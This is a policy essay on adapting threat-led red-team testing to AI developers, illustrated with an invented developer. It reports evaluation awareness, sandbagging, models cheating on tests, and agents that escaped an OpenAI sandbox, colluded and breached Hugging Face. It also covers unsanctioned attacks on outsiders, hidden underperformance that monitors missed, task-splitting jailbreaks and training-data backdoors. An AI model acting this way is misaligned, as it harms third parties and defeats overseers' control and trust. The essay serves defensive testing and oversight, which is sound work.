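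Li and colleagues' scores relate to the first difference. The evidence on the second is thin and mixed. Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other*, an essay on evaluation awareness, describes two of the main findings. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research found that a model took fewer covert actions when it reasoned that it was in a test. In 2026, Google DeepMind researchers found that recognising an artificial scenario didn't reliably improve Gemini's behaviour. When Gemini took the scenario for a puzzle or a hacking game, it behaved less ethically, and in one case it reasoned that blackmail was the solution.

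Both studies concerned the model's own misconduct, but a test of whether it will help a criminal could go wrong in similar ways. A model that suspects a safety test may refuse more often than usual, which makes the safeguards look stronger than they are. If it thinks the tester's request is a game, it may help more readily, and the safeguards will look weaker. A real attacker could exploit this by telling the model that the victim's network is part of a training exercise.

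In a capability evaluation, the main worry is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it could. Apollo Research (2025) tested for this by giving a model ten multiple-choice questions on a subject such as biology. While working on them, the model came across a note in which its developers wrote that they hoped for a low score and would have to make the model "unlearn" the subject if it did too well. If the model scored lower with the note than without it, that would suggest it was sandbagging.

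Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 states that monitoring found no sandbagging. It also ranks Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models Anthropic has tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, so the monitoring could have missed some sandbagging. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its analysis that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. *Plan B for Alignment* (Brazilek and Ornament, 2026) cites more recent results in which models did worse on tests that seemed to be about safety than on tests that seemed to be about capability.

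Sandbagging casts doubt only on low scores. GPT-6.2 Astra's success on Zero Energy, for example, can't be the result of holding back. An evaluator with little time should therefore look for sandbagging where a model does surprisingly badly, such as when it scores lower in virology than its predecessor.

### Cheating is a separate problem

High scores can be wrong too, because models sometimes cheat. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) defines cheating as reaching a goal through a shortcut that breaks the rules or falls outside the task. Every model AISI checked attempted to cheat without being prompted to, and AISI found attempts in all its cyber capability evaluations. Some models searched the internet for solutions, attacked machines that weren't the target, or probed the test software for the answer.

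| Model | Share of runs with a cheating attempt |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The Decoder published these rates. GPT-5.4's rate is based on 67 of 475 runs, so its small lead over GPT-5.6 Sol could easily be chance. The true rates may all be higher, because AISI found the attempts with an automated monitor that can miss some. More capable models didn't cheat more often, and AISI thinks a model's training matters more than its ability.

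In one case, AISI accidentally made a test impossible to solve by setting it up wrongly. The model wrote code and ran it on an outside service to try to get into AISI's test systems. The attempt set off a security alert, and AISI says it could have succeeded if those systems had been less secure.

Successful cheating makes a model look more capable than it is. AISI's staff therefore read transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and they know of no successful cheating in the results they have published. Asking the model whether it cheated would be quicker but unreliable, because models often didn't admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Many also never mentioned in their reasoning the shortcut they took.

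A model can cheat without being aware of a test. For example, a programming assistant can write code that passes a real customer's checks without doing what the customer wanted. A model that recognises a test can also still do the task honestly, but sometimes it recognises the test and cheats. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised a test of web research and decrypted the answers.

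*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that tempted models to take a forbidden shortcut, with and without an opening line announcing a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line made little difference to Claude Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. For Fable 5.2, the rate fell from 34% to 7%. If the same is true elsewhere, tests that Fable 5.2 recognises will understate how often it cheats in ordinary work. However, the experiment took only a couple of days, and these figures come from a single environment. In most of the others that peralice tried, Fable 5.2 hardly cheated at all.

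### Would a TIBER-style test be harder to recognise?

Tarnwick's blind misuse test would already look much like ordinary use to the model, because the tester works through a normal customer account and can ask for one small job at a time. A request to fix a script that sorts records looks the same whether it comes from a tester, a criminal or an honest programmer.

The victim is harder to make convincing. Tarnwick's testers can't break into a real political party the way Aldermark's testers attack a real bank, so their target is an isolated network with invented records. A model exploring it may notice that nobody else is logged in or that every file dates from the same afternoon. Internet access would make the network more realistic, but AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cyber test in July 2026 in which AI agents with that access took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

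Intelligence-based scenarios should help most with models that reason about the situation they are in. Singh and Chaudhary (2026) found in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* that smaller models recognised tests mainly from the format of the prompt, while larger ones often used higher-order reasoning. Even their larger models were far smaller than frontier models, so this may not hold at the frontier. If it does, testers will need to make the scenario itself plausible as well as tidy up the wording, with a believable attacker who has a reason to want these particular files. A threat intelligence provider can supply that.

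It is difficult to check whether a scenario is realistic enough, but Li and colleagues' software can help because it works with many existing tests and estimates how easily a model recognises each one. A test manager could run a rehearsal, mix its transcripts with transcripts from real use, and ask the model to tell them apart. If the model did this well, the testers would need to rewrite the scenario. If it did poorly, they would have some evidence that the scenario was convincing, but this evidence would be weaker because the questions may not have revealed what the model could detect, or the model may have answered dishonestly.

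A realistic scenario may not stay realistic for long, because models learn about tests from published material. Fable 5.1's knowledge runs to June 2026, so its training data could include any test description published before then. In *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, Cam (2026) suggests that developers remove information about specific tests and monitoring methods from the training data of potentially dangerous models. Cam acknowledges that the case rests heavily on intuition and conceptual argument, and wants more experiments before formally recommending it.

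Filtering might not be enough, because models also seem to become more aware of being tested during later training. Li and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that the share of tests in which Sonnet 4.5 voiced awareness rose from 20% to 80% during training. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk by the head of Apollo Research, describes a small training run in which awareness rose even after examples that showed it were removed.

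The secrecy of bank tests has an accidental advantage here, since a confidential scenario is unlikely to end up in a model's training data. Having the provider write new scenarios for each test would help for the same reason. But the public learns about AI tests mainly from what developers and testers publish, so a reasonable compromise would be to publish the results and general method and keep the detailed scenarios private until testers no longer need them.

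### Tests from real usage, and other remedies

Developers can also build tests from real conversations by removing the model's last answer and having a new model reply instead. The user's words are genuine, so they give the model less reason to suspect a test. But the earlier answers are still in the style of the model that wrote them, and Li and colleagues found that a detectable difference remained even after they regenerated the last nine messages. Developers could reduce this problem by using conversations with their own earlier models.

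Tests like these also raise privacy questions and cover only requests that somebody has already made. They work less well for agents, because a new model may take an action that the old one never tried, and the testers then have to invent the result. They are better for finding common faults in everyday conversations than for simulating a month-long break-in.

Another approach is to alter the model's internal activity during the test. Singh and Chaudhary removed cues of testing from the prompt and suppressed the internal signals associated with tests. Together, these steps changed the models' behaviour on about 71% of 200 prompts that had triggered strong awareness of being tested, more than either step did alone. An outside tester would need the developer's help to do this with a closed model, and the altered model is not quite the same as the one customers use.

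Developers can also try to make a model behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested, as Anthropic's published principles for Claude encourage it to do. Testers can check this with little effort by announcing the test in some runs and not in others, as peralice did. A large change in behaviour would be a warning. A small change is harder to interpret, because the model may have recognised the test even in the unannounced runs.

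Brazilek and Ornament suggest making ordinary use look more like a test, rather than making tests more realistic. Their proposal is aimed at a model with hidden bad aims that behaves well until it is sure the situation is real. In the Tarnwick example, the share of real conversations in which the model suspects a test would rise from 10% towards 80%, and the gap between test results and real use would shrink. But this could backfire if the model mistook real requests for a game. Google DeepMind's experiments suggest that some models would then behave worse and harm real people.

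## Can such tests be run safely and fast enough?

Testers can probably run a TIBER-style test of an AI developer safely, but they will need more than the precautions used in bank tests, because a capable model may attack outsiders on its own initiative during the test. Testing fast enough is harder, because nobody could repeat a year-long test for every new model, although the parts that concern the developer's staff don't need repeating that often.

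Aldermark's testers also attack live systems, but they are people bound by a contract that limits what they may do. The control team can halt them, and they must clean up afterwards. A model is not bound by a contract, and it can leave the agreed scope whether it is being tested or used by the testers as a tool.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a research model the company never meant to release. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which a model must exploit a particular flaw in a program to capture a flag. As is common in capability evaluations, OpenAI had switched off its filters for hacking requests. It relied instead on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without direct internet access. The models could install software only through Artifactory, a package store OpenAI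 ran on its own servers.

OpenAI's technical report of 26 August describes how agents in the test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, from 11 to 13 July. Each agent was a copy of a model working on one task. The tasks included 198 that no model has ever solved, some of which may be impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, then ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

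Three researchers from METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate, found one another through an improvised message board in Artifactory. About 700 joined the attack to help the other agents cheat, even though they had identified it as out of scope and unethical.

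OpenAI (2026) first said that the models were trying to get the test solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the models were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. If so, hiding the solutions better would not have prevented the attack.

The outside researchers did not examine how OpenAI had responded to the agents, so the evidence about missed alarms comes from the company itself:

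| Date (2026) | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through Artifactory, and around then an internal team sees some forbidden access | Agents keep using Artifactory |
| 27 June | An alarm goes off because agents are scanning the internal network | On-call staff trace it to ExploitGym and let the test continue |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken administrator control of Artifactory | OpenAI rebuilds Artifactory and resumes hacking tests on 7 July |
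| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | OpenAI doesn't notice |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects the intrusion and removes the intruder |
| 19–20 July | An alarm goes off because agents are inside OpenAI's own cloud systems | OpenAI connects the two attacks, tells Hugging Face and stops ExploitGym |

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. By then the company had reported the attack to law enforcement but didn't know who was behind it. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe.

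The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on 22 July that some experts thought OpenAI was wrongly blaming the technology. The timeline partly supports them. The agents found the flaws, but people let the test continue after the June alarm and restarted it two days after discovering that agents had taken over Artifactory. OpenAI accepts that it could have responded earlier.

The June decision is also a warning for blind tests. The on-call staff had correctly traced the alarm to a test, which may have reassured them. Tarnwick's control team could make the same mistake if it called off an alarm because "it's only the testers". It should first check that the activity matches the testers' log.

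OpenAI has since shut down the research model and put two separate layers of network controls around risky code. It is also extending its monitoring of models' reasoning to cover training and testing. A severe alert pages staff at any hour, and they should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says this monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach. That is encouraging, but OpenAI was judging an attack it had already studied, and the next one may look different.

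### Other models that left the test

Irregular had a smaller incident while testing OpenAI's models. Some of the models mistakenly had internet access and broke into a real website with the same name as the fictional company in their exercise. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), a person familiar with the matter said the companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards.

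In AISI's incident the same month, AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, so there was no escape. It ran one hacking challenge 122 times, and in 10 of those runs agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. In the most serious case, an agent invented several people and used them to pressure a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project, but the volunteer refused.

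AISI stopped every run within an hour of its first alarm, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. The alarm came from general network monitoring because nobody had built a monitor for the test itself. AISI also hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone. OpenAI explains that AISI still considered the actions unsanctioned because the task didn't require them and they involved real accounts outside the exercise.

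AISI then studied the problem in simulations, where other AI models simulate the network, the websites and the people. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra attacked targets outside its task more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. In a supply-chain attack, an intruder inserts malicious code into software that other people will install. Constantin's *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (2026) gives a much higher rate than the 12% in OpenAI's system card, so the result probably depends heavily on the set-up.

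Asking the model to get permission first may not solve this. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes a group of simulations that AISI chose because they were likely to tempt Astra. Astra tried to ask for permission in 81% of them, but in 27% it went ahead after receiving only automated replies.

Astra often suspected that it was in a simulation, so it might have been more careful with real targets. But AISI warns that other models have mistaken real environments for simulated ones and then acted without permission. Before connecting a model to anything real, Tarnwick's testers could still rehearse the scenario cheaply in a simulation and count how often the model goes out of scope.

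### Which TIBER controls would have helped?

Outside approval for a restart would probably have helped most. After a serious interruption, a bank must propose a way to continue, and the test manager must approve it. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on its own authority, before the leaders of its incident response understood that agents were communicating with one another. A test manager might have missed this too, but would at least have had a reason to ask how the agents had taken over Artifactory and whether they could do it again.

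OpenAI already had the power to halt the test on 27 June, but no rule required staff to use it. A control team could agree on such rules beforehand, for example that any contact with an outside system stops the test.

Written limits would also have helped. Explicit rules about the internet cut Astra's out-of-scope attacks to 0.4% of runs in the simulations in OpenAI's system card. OpenAI also found that models were over 100 times less likely to compromise its infrastructure when given ChatGPT's instructions and software. But 0.4% is still 40 in every 10,000 agents, and OpenAI had launched tens of thousands. AISI concluded from its own incident that containment shouldn't depend on the model choosing to stay inside.

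Cleaning up properly might have prevented part of the damage to OpenAI. The agents had left key material in Artifactory, and on 19 July a different model found it and gave itself administrator access. That day's intruders could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI later removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. Bank testers remove their hidden access at the end of a test, but with AI agents someone should remove it between runs. The clean-up should also cover outsiders, as it did when AISI worked with GitHub, which hosted the volunteer's project, to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had contacted.

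Other TIBER controls would have been too slow. Bank testers report to the test manager every week, but the agents went from their first command on a Hugging Face server to administrator access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. So some halts have to be automatic. OpenAI is working on a system that ends a test if the staff it pages don't respond.

Consent is the hardest part of TIBER to apply to model testing. Aldermark accepted the risk of its own test and got its supplier's agreement, whereas Hugging Face hadn't agreed to anything. A tester can't get permission from everyone a model might reach, so the sandbox has to protect them.

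### Findings that are dangerous in themselves

A successful test can also produce something worth stealing. During the July attack, agents copied a private collection of hacking tests, encrypted it and uploaded it in pieces to a public page. The records of a misuse test could do far more harm because they might contain working exploits or advice on making a pathogen.

Publishing the details of a software flaw usually does much less harm once most users have installed a fix. OpenAI told the affected developers about the flaws Astra had found in a browser and an operating system, and is withholding the products' names while users may still be exposed. Nobody can issue a fix for a biological weapon in the same way, so the details of a biological finding may have to stay secret indefinitely.

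Tarnwick could split its test report. One part would explain which safeguard failed, how much skill the tester needed, and what the company will change. The harmful answers would go in a separate file on an offline computer, open to two or three people with the right expertise. Testers could also collect less dangerous material. They may be able to stop once a model has clearly begun to help with a prohibited task, or they could use a harmless substitute, as the novices in the virus trial did.

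Tighter security can make tests worse if it keeps testers away from the evidence. A report by the British think tank RUSI (2026) therefore sets out the security risks of different kinds of access and controls that could reduce them. Assessing each kind of access separately seems more useful than deciding once whether to trust a tester, because someone who needs to try prompts on a model doesn't necessarily need a copy of it.

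### A year-long test and a new model every two weeks

Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026, its fourth model in seven weeks. A full TIBER test takes 62 weeks. At Google's recent pace, a developer would release about 35 models in that time, and about seven during a twelve-week attack alone. The models would not all be equally new, and the pace may not last.

Some outside evaluators have the opposite problem. They told Axios that they get only a few days and capped usage. The cap can affect the results as well as how much testing they can do. AISI has found that agents' measured ability changes when they can use more computing power, so a model that reaches its cap may look safer than it is.

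GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours per run on Zero Energy, so a tester who could do only one run at a time would finish four or five in three days. AISI completed its 12 runs in four days, so it must have done some in parallel. Better access would therefore make up for some of the lost time, and the developer can often provide it. Wijk and colleagues had unusually high usage limits at OpenAI, which let them analyse over a thousand transcripts quickly.

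Haste also makes tests less safe. In some of AISI's July runs, a badly configured prompt led the agent to treat going beyond its task as the only way to succeed. AISI now makes extra checks that each task has a legitimate solution, but these take time.

Testers can save time by not retesting everything with every model. A reasonable division might look like this:

| What to test | When to repeat it | Reason |
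|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Each clearly more capable model | Old results may be far too low |
| Refusals and filters | Each model, and each major change to the filters | A jailbreak may work on one version and not another |
| The sandbox | Before a clearly more capable model enters it | A stronger model may find a way out |
| Monitors that read a model's reasoning | Each model | Models differ in how much they reveal |
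| Monitoring of customer accounts | Yearly, and when attackers change their methods | It depends more on customers' behaviour than on the model |
| Staff response and escalation | Every year or two, and after a reorganisation | The same people and procedures deal with many models |

The sandbox belongs in the upper half of the table because AISI had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. Monitoring appears twice because some of it depends on the model. When testers told Astra to hide that it was deliberately underperforming, monitors that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of cases on one benchmark and none on another.

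The on-call decision of 27 June, by contrast, had little to do with which model was running. A blind test in the spring with an older model might have shown that staff had no clear rule for stopping an experiment, and the lesson would have applied to every later model. Tarnwick could therefore run one slow test of its staff each year and a short test of each important model, using scenarios and contracts the control team has prepared in advance. The short tests would still need a minimum length, and the developer will be tempted to shorten it unless a law sets a waiting period.

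### Can AI make the testers faster?

In a survey of 26 firms that carry out threat-led tests, 81% said they already use AI beyond the experimental stage (Pogorelec, 2026, *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves*). CREST, a body that accredits security testers, ran the survey, which mainly covered the firms' work for the financial sector. The firms use AI most for reports and assessments, followed by reconnaissance and preparation. Within a year, 65% expect it to support at least 40% of their testing tasks.

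Providers are much more cautious about letting AI carry out the attack. None of the 11 regulated providers that answered this question let AI act autonomously, and only one commercial provider said it lets it do so. After the July breach this caution looks sensible, but it limits how much time AI can save. If AI halved the six to nine weeks of threat intelligence and attack planning in a TIBER test, the whole test would be only three to four and a half weeks shorter, because the twelve-week attack and the approvals would take as long as before.

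Human approval can also distort the result. If an AI tool finds a way forward in seconds, then waits three hours for someone to approve it, the defenders get three hours they wouldn't have in a real attack. CREST recommends recording such changes and considering how they affect the conclusions. For Tarnwick, the control team could approve classes of harmless actions in advance and reserve individual approval for anything that involves a real person or an outside system.

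Of the firms that use AI to imitate attackers, 86% say it has made their imitations more accurate and realistic, though they have an interest in saying so. CREST's study also warns that a biased AI tool may give its imitations of different attackers the same generic habits. A bank that paid for three distinct scenarios would then get three versions of the same scenario, and could easily miss the problem.

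An AI tester may also do less than its best. In *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*, Kovacs (2026) reports that Astra quietly underperformed on safety research tasks such as red teaming, and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. This matters more as OpenAI moves towards continuous red teaming by its own models. If such a tester finds nothing, the system may be secure or the tester may not have tried. The control team could plant a few known flaws and check whether the AI finds them, though a model that recognised the planted flaws might report those and hold back on the rest. For important results, people or a different company's model should repeat part of the search.

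### Repair when there is no lasting patch

A bank can usually fix what a test finds, for instance by closing an account or updating a server. Many flaws in AI models have no such fix. Sinha and colleagues give the example of small changes to an image that make an AI system misidentify it. Researchers have studied these for more than a decade and made little progress. Jailbreaks have also persisted. Raconteur reported that AISI had found them in all 22 models it tested, and in February 2026 AISI published an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

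Ordinary software has a few flaws like this too. Spectre, a family of weaknesses in modern processors, has no general fix, so engineers block known attacks and make new ones harder to carry out. Sinha and colleagues recommend the same approach for AI. They would treat each kind of unfixable flaw as a class, record individual attacks under it, and build several layers of defence around the model. They also suggest allowing more time before testers publish such flaws, since more people may have to respond.

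OpenAI's repair of Artifactory in July shows that fixing only the known attack can leave others open. The company blocked the route that agents had used to gain control and removed the password they shared. Within two days of the rebuild, agents were back on the internet by another route.

Suppose Tarnwick's tester gets help with the activist's break-in by splitting the work into innocent-looking requests. A remediation plan would do better to address split-up tasks as a class than to add a quick filter for those exact requests. It should set out what each layer would do about such tasks. The filter might examine a whole day's requests together, the account monitor might look for a small business that suddenly starts scanning networks, and investigators might get the power to suspend a key immediately. As in a bank's plan, each measure needs an owner and a deadline. It also needs a date for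 the next test, because nobody can mark the flaw as closed.

Layers help most when they fail for different reasons. If three layers each stop 90% of attacks independently, one attack in a thousand gets through, but one in ten does if the same disguise works against all three. Retesters should attack the complete system and also test each layer with the others switched off, because otherwise a strong filter can hide the fact that a monitor is useless. They should also bring new variations of the attack, since Tarnwick will have prepared for the old one.

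Stricter safeguards can also block defenders. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the July attack with commercial frontier models, the providers' safeguards blocked them because the logs were full of real attack commands. They used an open model on their own machines instead. If Tarnwick tightens its filters after a test, the retest should include a few honest defenders who need the model's help urgently, to measure how much the new filters hinder them.

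## What would a full test of an AI developer look like, and who could order it?

A full test would have two linked parts. Before a new model's release, outside evaluators would test what it can do, with the developer's knowledge and help. Some weeks after the release, other testers would misuse the live service without warning the staff who guard it. In Europe, a public authority can already order something like the first part. For now, the second part can happen only if a developer volunteers.

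### An illustrative test of Tarnwick

This test is an illustration. Tarnwick, the test's staff, its results and the supervising authority are all invented. The test uses the activist scenario, in which someone with a stolen key gets Tarnwick's model to help them take a political party's supporter records. Tarnwick is about to release a model that seems much better at hacking than its last one.

| Role | Who fills it | What they know |
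|---|---|---|
| Test manager | An official of the public authority, with a deputy | Everything |
| Control team | Tarnwick's risk director (lead), its operations chief, a monitoring engineer, and a manager at its cloud company | Everything |
| Capability evaluators | A government AI institute | The announced test only |
| Threat intelligence provider | An outside firm | The scope, and anonymised summaries of past misuse |
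| Red team testers | Four people from a second outside firm | The attacker, the goal and the rules |
| Blue team | Abuse investigators, incident responders, filter engineers and customer support | The announced test only |

Tarnwick's board also knows about both parts, because it is accountable for them. The evaluators don't know about the blind test, because they talk to Tarnwick's staff every day and could give it away.

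| Weeks | Announced test | Blind test |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Agree on access, computing power and publication, and check the sandbox | Form the control team and open accounts for invented businesses |
| 5–10 | Test the model without safeguards, then with them, and report | Write the scenario while using the accounts normally |
| 11–13 | Release in week 11 | Update the intelligence, rehearse in a simulation and approve the plan |
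| 14–18 | | Run the 30-day campaign |
| 19–22 | | Tell the blue team, write both reports and replay the attack |
| 23–24 | | Agree on repairs and issue the attestation |

The whole test takes 24 weeks, compared with at least 62 for Aldermark. Most of the difference comes from a shorter attack and faster paperwork. The campaign lasts 30 days because the real one lasted a month, so the test would miss an attacker who took longer. The campaign also falls short of TIBER's minimum of three scenarios and twelve weeks. A fuller version would run a fraud campaign and an espionage campaign in the same month, with separate testers.

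In weeks 5 to 7, the evaluators use a version of the model without refusals or filters. It completes a simulated break-in in 18 of 20 runs, while the best open model completes it in three, a large enough gap to make the scenario worth running.

With the safeguards on, the model completes one run in 20. In that run, an evaluator split the break-in into small tasks that each looked harmless on its own. Tarnwick adjusts its filters. The evaluators spend week 10 checking the change and finishing their report, which Tarnwick and the authority receive at the same time. If Tarnwick changed the filters again just before the release, the test manager would record the announced test as incomplete.

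The control team also tells the provider that splitting up the work succeeded. The provider can use this in the blind test's scenario because an attacker could have found it out by trying. The testers never see the evaluators' prompts, because no activist would have them.

### Thirty days on the live service

To capture the two flags, the testers must copy a marked file of supporters from the invented party's isolated network, then turn it into a searchable database, as the real activist did. A flag counts only if Tarnwick's model does the main technical work. The control team supplies the first key and will replace it once if Tarnwick suspends it within two weeks. The control team gives no help with the break-in.

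The halt rules are in writing before the campaign starts:

- The run stops automatically if an agent contacts any address outside the test network.
- If the control team can't match an alarm to the testers' log within 30 minutes, it treats the alarm as a real attack and pauses the test.
- The operations chief steps in if staff are about to cut off real customers or warn other companies.
- Nobody restarts a halted run without the test manager's approval.

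Suppose Tarnwick's staff respond as in the earlier example, suspending the first key on day 11 and its replacement on day 20 without connecting them. The testers copy the file on day 8 and finish the database on day 14. Tarnwick bans both accounts, but too late to protect either flag. The reviewer who closed the alert on day 6 had a chance to stop the theft of the file two days before it happened.

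A fourth tester, working with an open model, still hasn't got in by day 30. That fits the evaluators' finding that Tarnwick's model gives an attacker more help, though this tester may be less skilled. The control team waits until day 30 to tell the blue team, in case an investigator connects the two keys after all.

The final report lists the day of each flag, including the first automatic one, the day of the first human decision, and how quickly the testers regained access after a ban. It also records whether staff wrongly banned any of three honest accounts that the control team had set up to look suspicious. Tarnwick can use these findings to fix several specific problems, although a detection rate can't be estimated from one campaign.

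Tarnwick's board and the authority get the full report, except for working attack code, which stays on an offline computer. The blue team gets the testers' log to compare with its own. Other developers receive an anonymised warning about the method. The public learns the dates, the scope and whether each part was complete. Once Tarnwick has repaired the weaknesses, the public also gets a general account of them.

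For its next model, Tarnwick repeats only the announced test. With the contracts in place and the sandbox checked, that takes six weeks.

### Attacking the developer's own network

TIBER needs the least change when the target is Tarnwick's own network, because an intruder would attack it much like a bank's. The ECB designed the framework for organisations that matter to a whole economy and have mature IT, so a young developer should probably fix the problems that ordinary penetration tests find before it undergoes a TIBER test.

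The usual three scenarios would work:

| Scenario | What is at stake | Flag |
|---|---|---|
| A state-backed group tries to steal the model | Confidentiality | Copy a file of random data that is as large as the model and has the same protection |
| An insider tries to tamper with the next model | Integrity | Add a marked, harmless document to the training data |
| Criminals try to extort the company | Availability | Gain the administrator rights needed to shut down a computing cluster |

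The dummy file lets testers find out whether anyone notices so much data leaving, without putting the real model at risk. The document in the second scenario matters because even a small change to the training data can be enough to compromise a model. *AI Integrity*, by Banerjee and Aarne (2026), cites Anthropic research in which 250 malicious documents could plant a backdoor in models of various sizes. The control team would have to remove the marked document before training began.

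A fourth scenario could start with one of Tarnwick's own AI agents. Banerjee and Aarne list misaligned agents among the possible attackers, alongside states, insiders and terrorist organisations. A year ago, this scenario might have had to use TIBER's one speculative slot. Agents took over part of OpenAI's systems in July, so a threat intelligence provider can now base it on a real case.

The testers can't match the strongest attackers, though. Banerjee and Aarne use a scale developed at RAND to describe three levels of attacker. The lowest has about ten experienced professionals and up to $1 million. The middle level, which includes many foreign intelligence agencies, has around 100 people working for a year with up to $10 million. The highest has 1,000 people, several years and close to $1 billion. TIBER's smallest permitted team is three people for twelve weeks, or 36 person-weeks, compared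 with about 5,000 for the middle level.

Leg-ups can make up for some of this difference. Testers could start with an employee's account, on the assumption that a foreign agency would eventually get one.

### A proposal for government-led exercises

Banerjee and Aarne want the US government to organise attacks of this kind on frontier developers. Their main concern is secret tampering, such as a coding model that inserts security flaws only when it recognises American software.

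Banerjee and Aarne's precedent is Eligible Receiver 97, a classified 1997 US Department of Defense exercise. A red team from the National Security Agency simulated coordinated attacks on critical infrastructure and military networks, using only publicly available tools and off-the-shelf equipment. The defences proved inadequate even against these fairly simple attacks. Banerjee and Aarne credit the findings with prompting the formation of what eventually became US Cyber Command. One famous success shows that officials can act on a bad result, but not that such exercises usually lead to reform.

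The new programme would have two parts, because few teams are good at both breaking into networks and tampering with models. Intelligence agencies would try to reach the training data, computing clusters and development systems. Specialist firms such as Gray Swan would start from an assumed level of access and try to corrupt a model.

The second part would use a copy of the training system, because damage to a real training run could cost millions. Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that this makes the test somewhat less realistic, and they are unsure how to test the poisoning of a model's earliest training data at all. In the first rounds, the attackers would get full access, knowledge of the defences and plenty of time. Later rounds would remove these advantages one by one to find the least protection with which the defenders can still catch the attack. TIBER has no such step, although a bank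 could learn a lot from repeating the same attack with fewer leg-ups.

The programme would begin with one or two large companies that volunteer, and add two or three more in the second year. By the third year, it could become compulsory for frontier developers that have federal contracts above a set value or that the government designates as critical infrastructure. The contract route might not need a new law, because a government can set conditions on what it buys. But this route would miss developers that sell little to the government, even if many criminals use their models.

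The main weakness is that the government would both organise the exercise and carry out part of the attack. A TIBER test manager can invalidate a test partly because the authority neither hires nor employs the attackers. Banerjee and Aarne suggest the Department of Homeland Security, the Department of Defense or the intelligence agencies as organisers. Homeland Security seems the best choice, since it could judge an attack carried out by someone else. A developer might also hesitate to show an intelligence agency how to break into its systems, and would want a firm promise that it would be told about every flaw the agency found.

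Banerjee and Aarne also propose a centre where developers and security agencies would exchange intelligence about attackers. The centre could produce an equivalent of the general threat report that the ECB recommends for each country's financial sector.

### Who has the authority?

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closest to authorizing someone to order the Tarnwick test. It lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model, appoint independent experts to do so, and demand access to the model. The Commission can use this power when it lacks the information to judge whether a developer is complying, or to investigate serious risks across the EU. It could therefore order an evaluation much like the announced half of Tarnwick's test. Because the power covers models, it probably does not extend to deceiving Tarnwick's staff for a month.

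Developers can voluntarily follow the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the code's July 2025 text, developers of the riskiest models should use qualified outside evaluators, with exceptions such as when a developer has looked for evaluators and found none. These developers should also name the attackers that their security is meant to withstand.

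An EU country could arrange tests of a developer's own network without any new European law. The ECB allows national authorities to extend TIBER to other sectors, and gives telecommunications as an example. The national authority would have to name AI developers in its published version of the framework. Developers could decline to be tested unless national law required it.

American state laws mostly concern disclosure. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that California (SB 53) and New York (the RAISE Act) already require developers to test their models and publish summaries and safety frameworks. Anthropic presents regular independent evaluation as a step beyond both laws. The Illinois legislature has passed SB 315, which stands out for requiring third-party audits, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*.

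Massachusetts may go further by requiring independent evaluators to test the most capable models for catastrophic risk. The state Senate passed this provision in July (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*), but the House version of the bill doesn't include it. Negotiators from both chambers have had the bill since 30 July, and it lapses if they don't agree by 5 January.

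The main federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) introduced in July 2026. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office sets out the bill's tiers. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to hire an "independent verification organisation", licensed by a new official in the Commerce Department. The organisation would judge whether the developer's safety framework, monitoring and safeguards adequately reduce catastrophic risk. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could restrict the model.

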